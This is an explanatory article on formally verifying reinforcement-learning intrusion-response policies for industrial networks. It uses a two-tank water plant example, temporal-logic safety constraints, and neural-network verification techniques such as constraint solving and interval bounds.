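# Formal verification of reinforcement-learning cyber-defence policies in industrial plants

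## Automated cyber defence in industrial plants and how it can do harm

Automated cyber defence software responds to intrusions in a computer network without waiting for a person to decide. In an industrial plant, the network runs a physical process, such as filling and emptying water tanks. The software's possible responses include rebooting machines, cutting connections and changing addresses, any of which can disturb the process. Researchers train such software by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the software observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and an engineer cannot tell from reading the thousands of numbers inside it what it will do in a situation that never came up in training.

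Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. Engineers already apply it to processor designs and railway signalling. For a cyber-defence policy, it would mean proving that the trained software (the defender) cannot push the physical process out of safe operation.

### The layers of an industrial network

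Engineers call the computers that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) of an office. The Purdue model, a widely used design for plant networks, divides them into layers. Le and Stadler built a small four-layer example at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, 2026).

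The enterprise layer holds office computers. Below it, the supervisory layer holds the operator screens, where staff watch the process and send it commands, and the workstations engineers use to program the controllers. The control layer holds the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are industrial computers that read sensors and drive valves, pumps and motors. The physical layer is at the bottom, and in this case consists of two water tanks. The plant consists of the physical process and its sensors, actuators and controllers.

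Intruders tend to work down from the office network to the plant equipment. In the KTH example, the attacker starts with access to an office machine, takes over a computer in the supervisory layer, and uses it to send commands to a PLC. This route exists because companies have connected their office and plant networks to make monitoring and data collection easier.

### Why an office remedy can stop a process

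Rebooting a suspect office computer interrupts someone's work for a few minutes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) warns that rebooting is usually unacceptable in a plant. Many industrial processes run continuously, and operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Control systems also have to respond on time, so a delay that an office user would never notice can count as a failure. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years and may lack the memory or computing power to run modern security software. Office security protects data first, whereas plant security puts human safety first and the process second. The guide states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

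The guide also lists accidents that security work or routine maintenance caused with no attacker involved. A ping sweep, one of the mildest things a security tool does, sends a short message to every address on a network to learn which machines answer. During one sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm whose controller was on standby swung about 180 degrees. Another sweep, meant to make an inventory, hung a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. A security consultant testing a gas utility's office network strayed into the part connected to the control system and locked that system up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

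Two further cases involve a reboot. At NASA, a security patch and the accompanying restart stopped a large engineering oven. A fire followed and destroyed spacecraft hardware. The restart had also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours. At the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia in 2008, staff installed an update on a single Windows computer. Its reboot reset data on the control system, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling-water reservoirs. The plant went into an emergency shutdown, which was an error on the safe side but lasted 48 hours.

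These anecdotes show how such incidents happen, but not how often. The damage spread through a link between a computer and a process that the people at the computer had evidently not considered. A program trained to reboot computers may account for such links no better than they did.

### The case for responding at machine speed

One reasonable reaction is to keep people in charge of every response. Le and Stadler note that industrial security guidelines mostly do this. The argument against it concerns response time.

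In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published tests of frontier AI models attacking an isolated copy of a factory network, with real controllers and a robotic arm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models met all eight of the firm's objectives. The fastest reported run took a little over 16 minutes from the first break-in at the network's edge to commands among the controllers. Existing safeguards slowed the models and in places blocked them temporarily, and the test rules required human approval before anything physical moved. Separate tests by the security company Frenos covered only planning attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten models Frenos tested produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts.

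Human defenders are slower. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* reports that a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval, whereas the simulated AI attacker took over the whole domain in six minutes. The experiment was not specific to industrial plants, and it supported a product that Booz Allen sells, but even a team twice as fast would have been too late.

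An operator who has to approve a reboot may know that the tank is nearly full. An automated defender that acts within seconds removes that check, so the software, or something placed around it, has to account for what the operator would have known.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, the system's state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Training runs many simulated episodes and makes small adjustments to the policy to raise the total reward.

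The usual mathematical form is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, d)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ after action $d$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. Le and Stadler count costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign. Their defender tries to minimise the expected total cost over an episode of $T$ steps:

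$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[C_t]$$

A real defender cannot see the state, because intruders do not announce how far they have got. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, therefore adds a set of observations and a function $Z(o \mid s, d)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $d$ has led to state $s$. The defender can then keep a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every state given everything observed and done so far. After action $d$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

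$$b'(s) = \frac{1}{\eta}\, Z(o \mid s, d) \sum_{\bar{s}} T(s \mid \bar{s}, d)\, b(\bar{s})$$

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, $Z$ gives more weight to states that make the new observation more likely, and $\eta$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

### A defender for two water tanks

The KTH study, published in September 2026, applies all of this to a plant small enough to describe completely. The supervisory layer has three machines, or hosts: two operator screens and one engineering workstation. Two PLCs control one water tank each. Le and Stadler emulated the network, with a software container for each component, and attacked it repeatedly.

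In their model, each host is at one of five stages of intrusion: undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited or inspected. The attacker has learned from an inspected host how to control the PLCs, and can tamper with a tank only through such a host. Each tank is either normal or corrupted. The state also includes the attacker's latest action, which brings the total to 7,500 states.

The defender has seven options. It can do nothing, reset one of the three hosts, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything in the supervisory and control layers at once. A reset reboots the machine, renews its credentials and changes its address, which throws the attacker out but also interrupts the machine's normal work for a while. When the defender resets a PLC, for instance, the operator screens and the workstation need its new address before they can communicate with it again. The study acknowledges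 that a reset can temporarily disrupt industrial operations.

The defender observes only six numbers. In every 30-second period it receives the count of packets crossing between the network's layers, the count between each of the three hosts and the office network, and the count between each of the two PLCs and the supervisory layer. Ordinary work also produces packets, so a high count may come from an intruder or from an engineer who is busier than usual.

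Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods, or 14 days of running time, to learn how the counts relate to attacks. This was far too little to estimate the full function $Z$, which would have required roughly 100 million measurements, or about 2,000 for each of the model's 52,500 combinations of state and defender action. They instead estimated how the counts vary with the attacker's current action alone, so a reset does not itself affect the traffic in their simulator.

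The costs express what the defender should care about:

| Situation or action | Cost per period |
|---|---|
| Host undiscovered or discovered | 0 |
| Host scanned | 0.2 |
| Host exploited | 1.5 |
| Host inspected for control of the PLCs | 3.5 |
| Tank corrupted | 10 |
| Resetting a host | 2 |
| Resetting a tank process | 3 |

The high penalty for a corrupted tank is meant to put the physical process first, and the penalties for resets are meant to discourage needless disruption. Accepting a penalty of 3 now to avoid a possible 10 in the next period is worthwhile once the probability of corruption exceeds 30%. Corruption lasts until a reset removes it, so the threshold is lower over a longer horizon. A defender that minimises the total penalty will therefore sometimes restart a healthy process. This would be consistent with the policy's design, which trades penalties off against each other.

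Le and Stadler trained their defenders with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. One defender received raw packet counts from the latest period only, and another received them from the latest four. The third used a particle filter, which approximates the belief update above because the exact update is too slow to compute over so many states. The filter keeps 500 guesses at the full state of the network. Each period it moves every guess forward according to the model and favours those that fit the new packet counts. The policy then receives the share of guesses in which the workstation has been exploited, the share in which the first tank is corrupted, and so on.

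The comparisons were a simple threshold rule and an idealised defender that could see the full state and the attacker's actions. Every defender faced three kinds of attacker. One took the shortest path to the tanks, another explored widely first, and an adaptive one avoided machines that the defender had recently reset.

The particle-filter defender did best of the three. It beat the threshold rule in simulation, and its costs were close to those of the fully informed defender both in simulation and on the emulated network. Its costs were somewhat higher on the emulated network than in the simulator where it had trained. Training took about an hour on a laptop processor. Oddly, using packet counts from four periods tended to work worse than using counts from one.

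This is a good result for intrusion response, but the defender that performed almost as well as one with full information had been given a model of how the attacker behaves. The filter needs that model to move its 500 guesses forward, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. Le and Stadler did not study how well the approach carries over to other networks or attacks.

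They write that their work "currently does not consider operational safety", and they intend to add safety constraints when they move to an industrial testbed. An upper limit on the water level could not simply be added to the current model, because it records a tank only as normal or corrupted. A reset returns a process to normal by the next step, and the interruption adds a penalty of 3 whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow. Actions also take effect at once, whereas Le and Stadler point out that real ones have different durations and delays. A low total penalty in this study therefore indicates that the defender contained the attacker efficiently, but not what the resets would have done to the water.

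### Other attempts on industrial systems

Earlier automated responses for industrial networks relied on rules that experts wrote by hand, for example to reconfigure a firewall when an alarm went off. A growing number of studies use reinforcement learning instead. Le and Stadler report in their survey that most of these studies assume the defender can see the attacker's progress, an assumption they call unrealistic.

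The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded work closer to real equipment through the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led from March 2022 to March 2025. In *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), Frazer-Nash announced a "world-first demonstration" of a defender working without human direction on an industrial control system typical of military ones. It presented the three years of research as evidence that autonomous responses on real networks are feasible, though key challenges to operational use remain. The announcement is weak evidence of safety because it did not include measurements of how the defender's actions affected the controlled process. In other parts of the programme, military users tried different ways of dividing decisions between people and software.

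### What formal verification is

Le and Stadler evaluated each trained defender on the emulated network against the three attackers, running 20 episodes of 100 decisions for each attacker. This came to 6,000 decisions per defender and took about 17 hours per attacker. This is testing, which means running the system on a selection of cases and observing the results. If each of the six packet counts could take just 1,000 values, there would be $10^{18}$ possible observations in a single period, and 6,000 decisions would sample almost none of them. The sample is also skewed, since it contains only traffic that those three attackers and the simulated staff happened to produce.

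Formal verification tries to cover every case, and it needs a specification, a model and a proof. The specification is the safety constraint, written so that a program can check it. The model is a mathematical description of the system being verified, which may be the neural network alone or the network together with the plant. The proof shows that nothing the model allows can violate the specification.

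One requirement is that the defender never resets both tanks in the same period. Only one of the seven actions, the full reset, does that. The policy of the defender that reads one period of raw counts is a function of six numbers, so verifying the requirement means showing that no values of those numbers, within stated ranges, lead the policy to choose the full reset. A verification program calculates with whole ranges of input at a time, so it doesn't have to try $10^{18}$ cases one by one. If the policy violates the requirement, the program may find a counterexample, which is a set of six counts at which the policy chooses the full reset.

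A proof of this kind applies only to what its model represents. The current KTH model does not represent the water level, so no proof based on it could rule out an overflow.

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its model is right. Testing is not sound if passing every test is taken as a verdict of "safe", because an untested input might still lead to unsafe behaviour. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. A method is complete if it always reaches a definite verdict given enough time, though that may be years.

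Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. They calculate an overestimate of everything the policy might do. If even the overestimate satisfies the specification, so does the policy. If it does not, the result is "unknown", because the policy may be dangerous or the estimate may just be too loose.

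## What it means not to disrupt a plant

To prove that a defender does not disrupt a plant, we first need a written definition of disruption. The emergency shutdown at the Hatch reactor was safe but stopped the plant, so safety and continued operation are separate requirements. A single water tank is enough to show most of the difficulty.

### A tank to calculate with

Suppose the water in a tank must stay between 500 and 800 mm deep. This range is the tank's safe envelope, the set of physical states the plant must never leave. In normal operation, a PLC holds the level between 600 and 700 mm. Resetting the PLC removes control for 60 seconds, during which the level may drift by up to 1 mm per second in either direction. Once the PLC is running again, it brings the level back towards the normal range at 0.5 mm per second. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

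A reset can move the level by at most 60 mm. If the level is in the normal range when a reset starts, it stays between 540 and 760 mm, which is safe. Two resets in a row could raise the level from 700 to 820 mm, which is unsafe. A single reset is safe if the level is between 560 and 740 mm when the reset starts.

A pause between resets helps, but a pause that is long enough for two resets may be too short for three. After a reset that ends at 760 mm, 40 seconds of control bring the level down to 740 mm, and a second reset then peaks at exactly 800 mm. After another 40 seconds the level is still 780 mm, so a third reset could take it to 840 mm. If the PLC has $g$ seconds of control between resets, and $g$ is no more than 120, the highest possible level after $n$ resets is

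$$h_n = 760 + (n-1)(60 - 0.5g)$$

With a pause of 100 seconds, the peak can rise 10 mm with each reset. The first five resets stay within the envelope, but the sixth may exceed it by reaching 810 mm. Only a pause of 120 seconds gives the PLC time to undo the whole drift, so the number of resets no longer matters. Each reset takes 60 seconds, so resets then start 180 seconds apart.

### Five kinds of constraint

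Temporal logic is a notation for requirements of this sort. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" ($\wedge$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if ... then" ($\rightarrow$). In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula applies to one run of the system, a sequence of states. The formula $G\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, $F\,p$ means that it holds now or at some later step, and $X\,p$ means that it holds at the next step. Related logics add time limits to these operators or attach a probability to the whole formula.

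Here is one constraint of each kind, where $h$ is the water level and $r$ is true at the moment a reset of the PLC starts:

| Kind | In plain words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The level is always between 500 and 800 mm | $G\,(500 \le h \le 800)$ |
| Timing | Every control message arrives within 50 milliseconds | $G\,(\mathit{sent} \rightarrow F_{\le 50\,\mathrm{ms}}\,\mathit{arrived})$ |
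| Action | The defender never resets both operator screens in one decision | $G\,\neg(\mathit{reset}_1 \wedge \mathit{reset}_2)$ |
| Temporal | After a reset starts, no other starts for 180 seconds | $G\,(r \rightarrow G_{(0,180\,\mathrm{s})}\,\neg r)$ |
| Probabilistic | With probability at least 99.9%, the level stays within its limits for a day | $P_{\ge 0.999}\,[\,G_{\le 24\,\mathrm{h}}\,(500 \le h \le 800)\,]$ |

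The action constraint is the easiest to check, because it concerns one decision at a time and checking it requires no model of the plant. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and describes it as the most mature part of the field. However, satisfying the constraint may not achieve its purpose, which is presumably that operators always have a working screen. If a screen takes 60 seconds to restart and the defender decides every 30 seconds, the defender can reset one screen now and the other at its next decision, leaving both down for 30 seconds. Ruling that out requires a constraint on the state of the network, $G\,\neg(\mathit{down}_1 \wedge \mathit{down}_2)$, and a model of how long a reset lasts.

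The simplest KTH defender cannot, on its own, meet a temporal constraint such as a minimum gap between resets, because it reads only the latest six packet counts. Given the same counts, a fixed policy of that kind makes the same choice whether the last reset was 30 seconds or ten minutes ago. To enforce the gap, the designer would need to add the time since the last reset to the policy's inputs or place a filter after the policy.

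With decisions every 30 seconds, 180 seconds is six steps, and ordinary LTL can express the gap without a clock:

$$G\,(r \rightarrow X\neg r \wedge X^2\neg r \wedge \dots \wedge X^5\neg r)$$

A verification program checks a formula like this by turning it into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run step by step and enters a failure state if the run breaks the rule. Besides the failure state, this automaton needs one state in which a reset is allowed and five to count down the blocked steps. Combining these six states with the 7,500 of the KTH model gives up to 45,000. More complicated formulas need larger automata, and Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

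Timing constraints matter because a defender can disturb a process by delaying messages, even without resetting anything. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps changing a water plant's network configuration to confuse intruders. It allows 50 milliseconds for control traffic and reports a 99th-percentile jitter, or variation in delay, of 8.9 milliseconds. This is well within the limit, but the formula in the table covers every message, and a 99th percentile leaves out the worst 1% of measurements.

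A physical constraint depends on everything that happens to the water, including the attacker's actions, and it applies to whole runs. Marzari and colleagues count a policy as violating such a constraint if any run possible in the model breaks it. They point out that a policy can look sound at every step and still fail because small errors add up, as happens with the sixth reset in the tank.

The probabilistic constraint allows some bad runs but limits their probability. The 99.9% in the table is only an example, since industrial safety standards set their own failure rates.

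### Penalties and average-cost limits

Le and Stadler's defender has costs but no constraints of any of these kinds. Adding a finite penalty for leaving the envelope, however large, would still let the policy reset when the chance of leaving is small enough. If the penalty is 1,000 and a reset would save an expected 5 in damage from the attack, a policy that minimises expected cost will reset whenever the chance of leaving the envelope is below 0.5%. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold to five in a million.

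The calculation also assumes that training finds the best policy. The penalty affects the policy only through simulated episodes in which the defender is penalised. One training run in the KTH study had 500 rounds of 100 episodes, with 100 decisions per episode, or five million decisions. A dangerous situation that arises once in ten million decisions would probably never occur during that run, in which case the size of the penalty would make no difference.

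*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a defender that uses such a penalty only to shape learning. A separate shield filters the policy's actions and determines which ones the defender may carry out. The paper's reason is that "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them."

Another approach is to limit a penalty instead of adding it to the total. In a constrained Markov decision process, the optimal policy has the lowest total penalty among those that keep the average of a second quantity at or below a limit. Suppose that quantity is the number of seconds the tank spends outside its envelope, with a limit of one second per episode. A policy that keeps the tank inside its envelope for 99 episodes and overfills it for 100 seconds in the hundredth meets the limit, even if the overflow ruins a pump.

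The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates expected, probabilistic and state-wise limits. With $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$ and $K$ for the safe envelope, they are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d, \qquad P(h_t \notin K \text{ for some } t) \le \delta, \qquad h_t \in K \text{ for every } t$$

A limit on the average number of times the level leaves the envelope per episode also limits the probability that it leaves at all. If $N$ is the number of times this happens in an episode, Markov's inequality gives $P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$. A policy that kept the average at or below 0.001 would therefore leave the envelope in at most one episode in a thousand. However, a learning algorithm estimates the average from sampled episodes, so training towards the limit does not prove that the policy meets it.

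*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) similarly concludes that process plants in general typically need constraints to hold at every time step, both during training and in use. Standard constrained methods mostly satisfy them only on average, and only once training is over. Training in a simulator, as Le and Stadler did, protects the plant during training but not afterwards.

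### When the defender does nothing

A defender that never acts meets every constraint on its own actions. It never resets both screens, never resets twice within 180 seconds and never delays a message, but it also lets the attacker win. In Booz Allen's fastest test, the AI attacker reached the controllers in the time the KTH defender would take to make about 32 decisions.

In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reports responding to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of the work. The victims included critical infrastructure organisations.

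One way to rule out the idle defender is to require a response, for example that every compromise ends within five minutes:

$$G\,(\mathit{compromised} \rightarrow F_{\le 5\,\mathrm{min}}\,\neg\mathit{compromised})$$

A defender cannot react to an intruder whose traffic looks like ordinary work, so no proof can guarantee containment of every possible intruder. A more modest approach is to train the defender to contain attacks and to make the limits on the plant hard constraints. The proof then covers only the limits, and tests have to show how well the defender contains attacks.

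The physical constraint also rules out a defender that does nothing, provided the model includes an attacker who can move the water. But if that attacker is strong enough, every defender may fail. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) describes this problem in training for power grids, where worst-case attacks can make the constraints impossible to satisfy and so prevent the algorithm from learning an effective policy.

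### "The plant stays safe" or "the defender does not make it less safe"

Suppose an attacker controls the PLC and is raising the water in a tank by 1 mm per second, and the level is 750 mm when the defender has to decide what to do. If the defender does nothing, the level passes 800 mm, the top of the tank's envelope, after 50 seconds and keeps rising. If it resets the PLC, the level may rise for another 60 seconds, to 810 mm, but the restored PLC then brings it back to 800 mm within 20 seconds. A check for "the plant stays safe" rejects both choices because neither guarantees that the tank stays within its envelope, even though the reset is the better choice.

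This suggests a weaker requirement, that the defender's action does not make the plant less safe than doing nothing would. Let $W(s, d)$ be the furthest the level can go outside the envelope after action $d$ in state $s$. The requirement is then

$$W(s, \text{reset}) \le W(s, \text{nothing})$$

Here the reset leads to an excursion of at most 10 mm, while doing nothing leads to one that continues until the tank overflows or someone intervenes.

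Suppose instead that the alarm is false, and the level is 750 mm because a healthy PLC is still correcting the drift from an earlier reset. Left alone, the PLC will return the level to 700 mm in 100 seconds. A reset could push it to 810 mm, causing an overflow that would not otherwise happen, yet the same reset at the same level is the remedy when the alarm is real. The defender has to choose without knowing whether the alarm is real, and requiring the reset to be harmless in both cases would forbid it.

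Requiring that a defence policy leave the plant no less safe than it would have been without intervention is weaker than requiring that the plant stay safe, but it is harder to check. Whether the plant stays safe concerns a single run, so engineers can check it in a model and also monitor it in the real plant with a level sensor. "No less safe" compares two futures that start from the same state, and only one of them happens in the real plant. Computer scientists call a requirement that compares runs a hyperproperty. Linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot in general express hyperproperties, because an LTL formula applies to each run separately. A verification program can simulate both futures, but the result depends on what the attacker would have done if left alone, which is usually the least certain part of the model.

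A third option avoids that dependence by limiting when the defender may act:

$$G\,(r \rightarrow 560 \le h \le 740)$$

If every reset starts within this range and the drift stays below 1 mm per second, no reset can take the level out of the envelope. This argument requires no model of the attacker's plans, but the defender must know the water level, which the KTH defender does not observe. The rule also blocks the reset at 750 mm in the attack described above, when a reset is most needed. The designer has to decide what the defender should do then, such as call an operator, close the inlet valve or get permission to break the rule. This is probably the most useful form for a first guarantee, because it covers the danger that the defender itself adds, though not the harm that the attacker does.

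### Isolating a compromised controller

Cutting a PLC off from the network is a standard response to an intrusion, but it may endanger the plant as well as protect it. If the PLC's own program is intact, isolation blocks the attacker's commands and the PLC keeps the tank level between 600 and 700 mm, although the operators can no longer see the level on their screens. If the attacker has already changed the program, isolation leaves the malicious version running and prevents the operators from correcting it remotely.

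Attackers do change these programs. In July, US agencies updated their April advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), with guidance on detecting malicious changes to reusable code in Rockwell Automation PLCs. They reported that the attackers had also targeted equipment from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

A constraint such as "never isolate a PLC" would therefore be too strict, and "always isolate a compromised PLC" would be dangerous. A more sensible rule would allow isolation only after something has compared the PLC's program with a trusted copy:

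$$G\,(\mathit{isolate} \rightarrow \mathit{program\ intact})$$

A PLC that fails the comparison needs a different response, such as restoring the program or shutting down the process by other means.

CISA and four other parts of the US government discuss the same dilemma in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Zero trust security assumes that intruders are already inside the network. The document warns that isolating plant systems aggressively can itself lead to safety incidents or stop production. It recommends that security teams and operators work out which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. If intruders have reached the safety systems' network, shutting down may be the right choice, because the loss from a shutdown is financial. If they have reached only a disconnected engineering workstation, the owner may decide to keep the plant running.

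### Where the limits come from

The numbers in a specification come mostly from work that process engineers have done for other reasons. One common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant section by section, combines quantities such as flow, level and pressure with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what protects against it. In the example tank, "more level" would lead the team to the overflow limit of 800 mm.

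System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, suits a cyber defender better because it starts from control actions. The analyst asks when it would be hazardous to take an action, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For a reset of the tank's PLC, hazardous cases include resetting at 750 mm in a false alarm, failing to reset while an attacker fills the tank, resetting again within 180 seconds, and taking longer than 60 seconds to restart. The traditional analysis of a plant may include none of these cases, because nobody expected software to reboot the controller on its own.

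Alarm limits sit inside the safe envelope to leave time for a response. If the tank's safe limit is 800 mm, the level can rise by 1 mm per second and operators need 60 seconds to react, the high alarm has to be at 740 mm or lower. Using alarm limits as the specification gives a margin but also rules out some harmless actions.

Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, whose sensors and controllers are separate from those that run the process. It forces the plant into a safe state when a limit is crossed, for example by closing the tank's inlet valve. A mistake by the defender is then more likely to cause an unnecessary shutdown than a spill. This protection holds only if neither the attacker nor the defender can interfere with the safety system. CISA lists Trisis, malware built to attack such systems, among the known threats to industrial plants. The April 2026 document recommends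 separating control systems from safety systems on the network. A natural action constraint for the defender is never to interact with a safety controller.

### Official guidance

The main international guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary.

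CISA and its partners advise plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and possible delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want failsafes that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, and they advise owners to set thresholds for safe behaviour and for when the plant should stop relying on AI. They recommend that testing begin on separate equipment and move to more realistic systems, including real hardware, before the software is used in production.

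The thresholds for safe behaviour correspond to a safe envelope, and the concern about delays corresponds to a timing constraint. An owner who wants a formal specification can take from the agencies a list of what to specify but has to supply the values, since timing requirements vary widely between industries. The agencies also note that current AI standards are written mainly for office systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

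Keeping a person in the loop makes it hard to respond in seconds, and there is pressure to allow more automation. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, made 18 recommendations to the US government in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, and one of their aims was the use of AI-enabled defences in industrial systems. A possible compromise is to have people approve actions in advance. A CISA alert from the same month, which covers networks of all kinds, advises organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. A plant could do the same for software by approving each action the defender may take and the conditions for taking it.

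In the April 2026 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that engineers, safety specialists and operations staff review every change to a plant's configuration, with a full backup immediately before and after. A reset that gives a PLC a new address and new credentials is arguably such a change, and no review board can meet within a 30-second decision period. The board would have to review the defender's whole list of actions before anyone switched the defender on, and the conditions it set for each action would become the specification to verify.

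## Proofs about a single decision of the neural network

Engineers prove an action constraint with a single-step check, which verifies that the policy does not choose a forbidden action for any input in a given set. The only model they need is the neural network itself, which they have in full.

### Stating the claim

The KTH policy takes in what the defender observes and calculates a score for each of the seven actions. Write $f_j(x)$ for the score of action $j$ on input $x$, $X$ for the set of inputs to cover, and $k$ for the forbidden action. If the defender carries out the action with the highest score, the claim to prove is

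$$\text{for every } x \in X: \quad \max_{j \neq k} f_j(x) > f_k(x)$$

For the policy never to choose $k$ in $X$, some other action must outrank $k$ at each input, but that action can differ between inputs. Requiring the policy to choose $k$ throughout $X$ is harder, because $k$ must outrank all six alternatives at every input.

During training, Proximal Policy Optimization draws actions at random, favouring those with higher scores, so that the policy explores. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that learned network controllers mostly switch to the highest-scoring action after training. If a defender keeps drawing at random, a proof that the forbidden action never scores highest shows only that its probability is below one half.

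The check is for actions that are wrong only in some circumstances, which $X$ describes. $X$ is usually a box, meaning a range for each input. If an action should never be taken, no proof is needed, because the designer can delete it from the list of actions.

A box can contain inputs that never occur. In the KTH plant, five of the six counts are parts of the sixth, the total number of packets crossing between layers, so the total cannot be smaller than their sum. A box of six independent ranges can include inputs that break this rule. A proof over the box still covers every real input in it, but a counterexample may be an input that never occurs. If so, the engineer adds the missing constraint and runs the check again.

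### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a function to it, most often $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a tiny policy has two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is the nearness of the water to a level limit, from 0 in the middle of the safe envelope to 1 at either end. The second, $x_2$, is the strength of the intrusion alarm, from 0 to 1. The policy chooses between waiting and resetting the tank's controller, and the score of "wait" minus the score of "reset" is

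$$D(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 0.5$$

The specification forbids a reset when the nearness is 0.8 or more, however strong the alarm. A program therefore has to show that $D$ is positive whenever $x_1$ lies in $[0.8, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0, 1]$.

A person can solve this example by hand. Neither ReLU ever receives a negative number, so both leave their inputs unchanged. The $x_2$ terms then cancel, which gives $D = x_1 - 0.5$. The smallest value of $D$ is 0.3, so the policy always waits. Nobody can spot such cancellations in a network with hundreds of neurons, so verification programs use more systematic methods.

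### Constraint solving

One method is to search for an input that breaks the rule or prove that none exists. A program writes the network as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the condition $D \le 0$, and looks for a solution within $X$. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the rule holds for every input in $X$.

The weighted sums are linear equations. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases. Either its input is at least zero and passes through unchanged, or its input is at most zero and the output is zero. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver works through combinations of these cases and abandons a combination as soon as it leads to a contradiction. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver represents each choice as a variable that is either 0 or 1 and uses standard optimisation methods.

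The example has two ReLUs and so four combinations, but the only one that matters is the one in which both pass their inputs through. In that case, a violation would need both $x_1 \le 0.5$ and $x_1 \ge 0.8$, which is impossible.

Le and Stadler used policy networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. If those neurons were ReLUs, there would be $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Solvers avoid checking most of them by first computing which neurons can never switch within $X$, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

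### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic avoids the case analysis. It pushes ranges of numbers through the network one layer at a time. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.8 and 2, and the second ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest possible second term from the smallest possible first term gives

$$D \ge 0.8 - 1 - 0.5 = -0.7$$

This bound on $D$ is correct, but it doesn't prove the rule, which needs a lower bound above zero. The estimate is so poor because it uses $x_2 = 0$ in the first neuron and $x_2 = 1$ in the second, although both neurons receive the same alarm strength.

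Cutting the alarm range into smaller pieces limits the mismatch. If $x_2$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5, the first neuron gives at least 1.05 and the second at most 0.5, so $D$ is at least 0.05. With $k$ equal pieces, the lower bound on $D$ is $0.3 - 1/k$ for every piece. This bound is −0.2 for two pieces, about −0.03 for three and 0.05 for four, so four pieces are enough for a proof.

This method becomes harder with more inputs because the number of boxes grows exponentially. Cutting each of the KTH defender's six packet counts into four parts produces 4,096 boxes, which is easy to handle. Doing the same with 25 inputs produces about $10^{15}$.

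### Linear bounds

A better estimate tracks how each number depends on the inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that their program does this by bounding the output from below with a linear function of the inputs, so that terms from an input that appears in two places can cancel.

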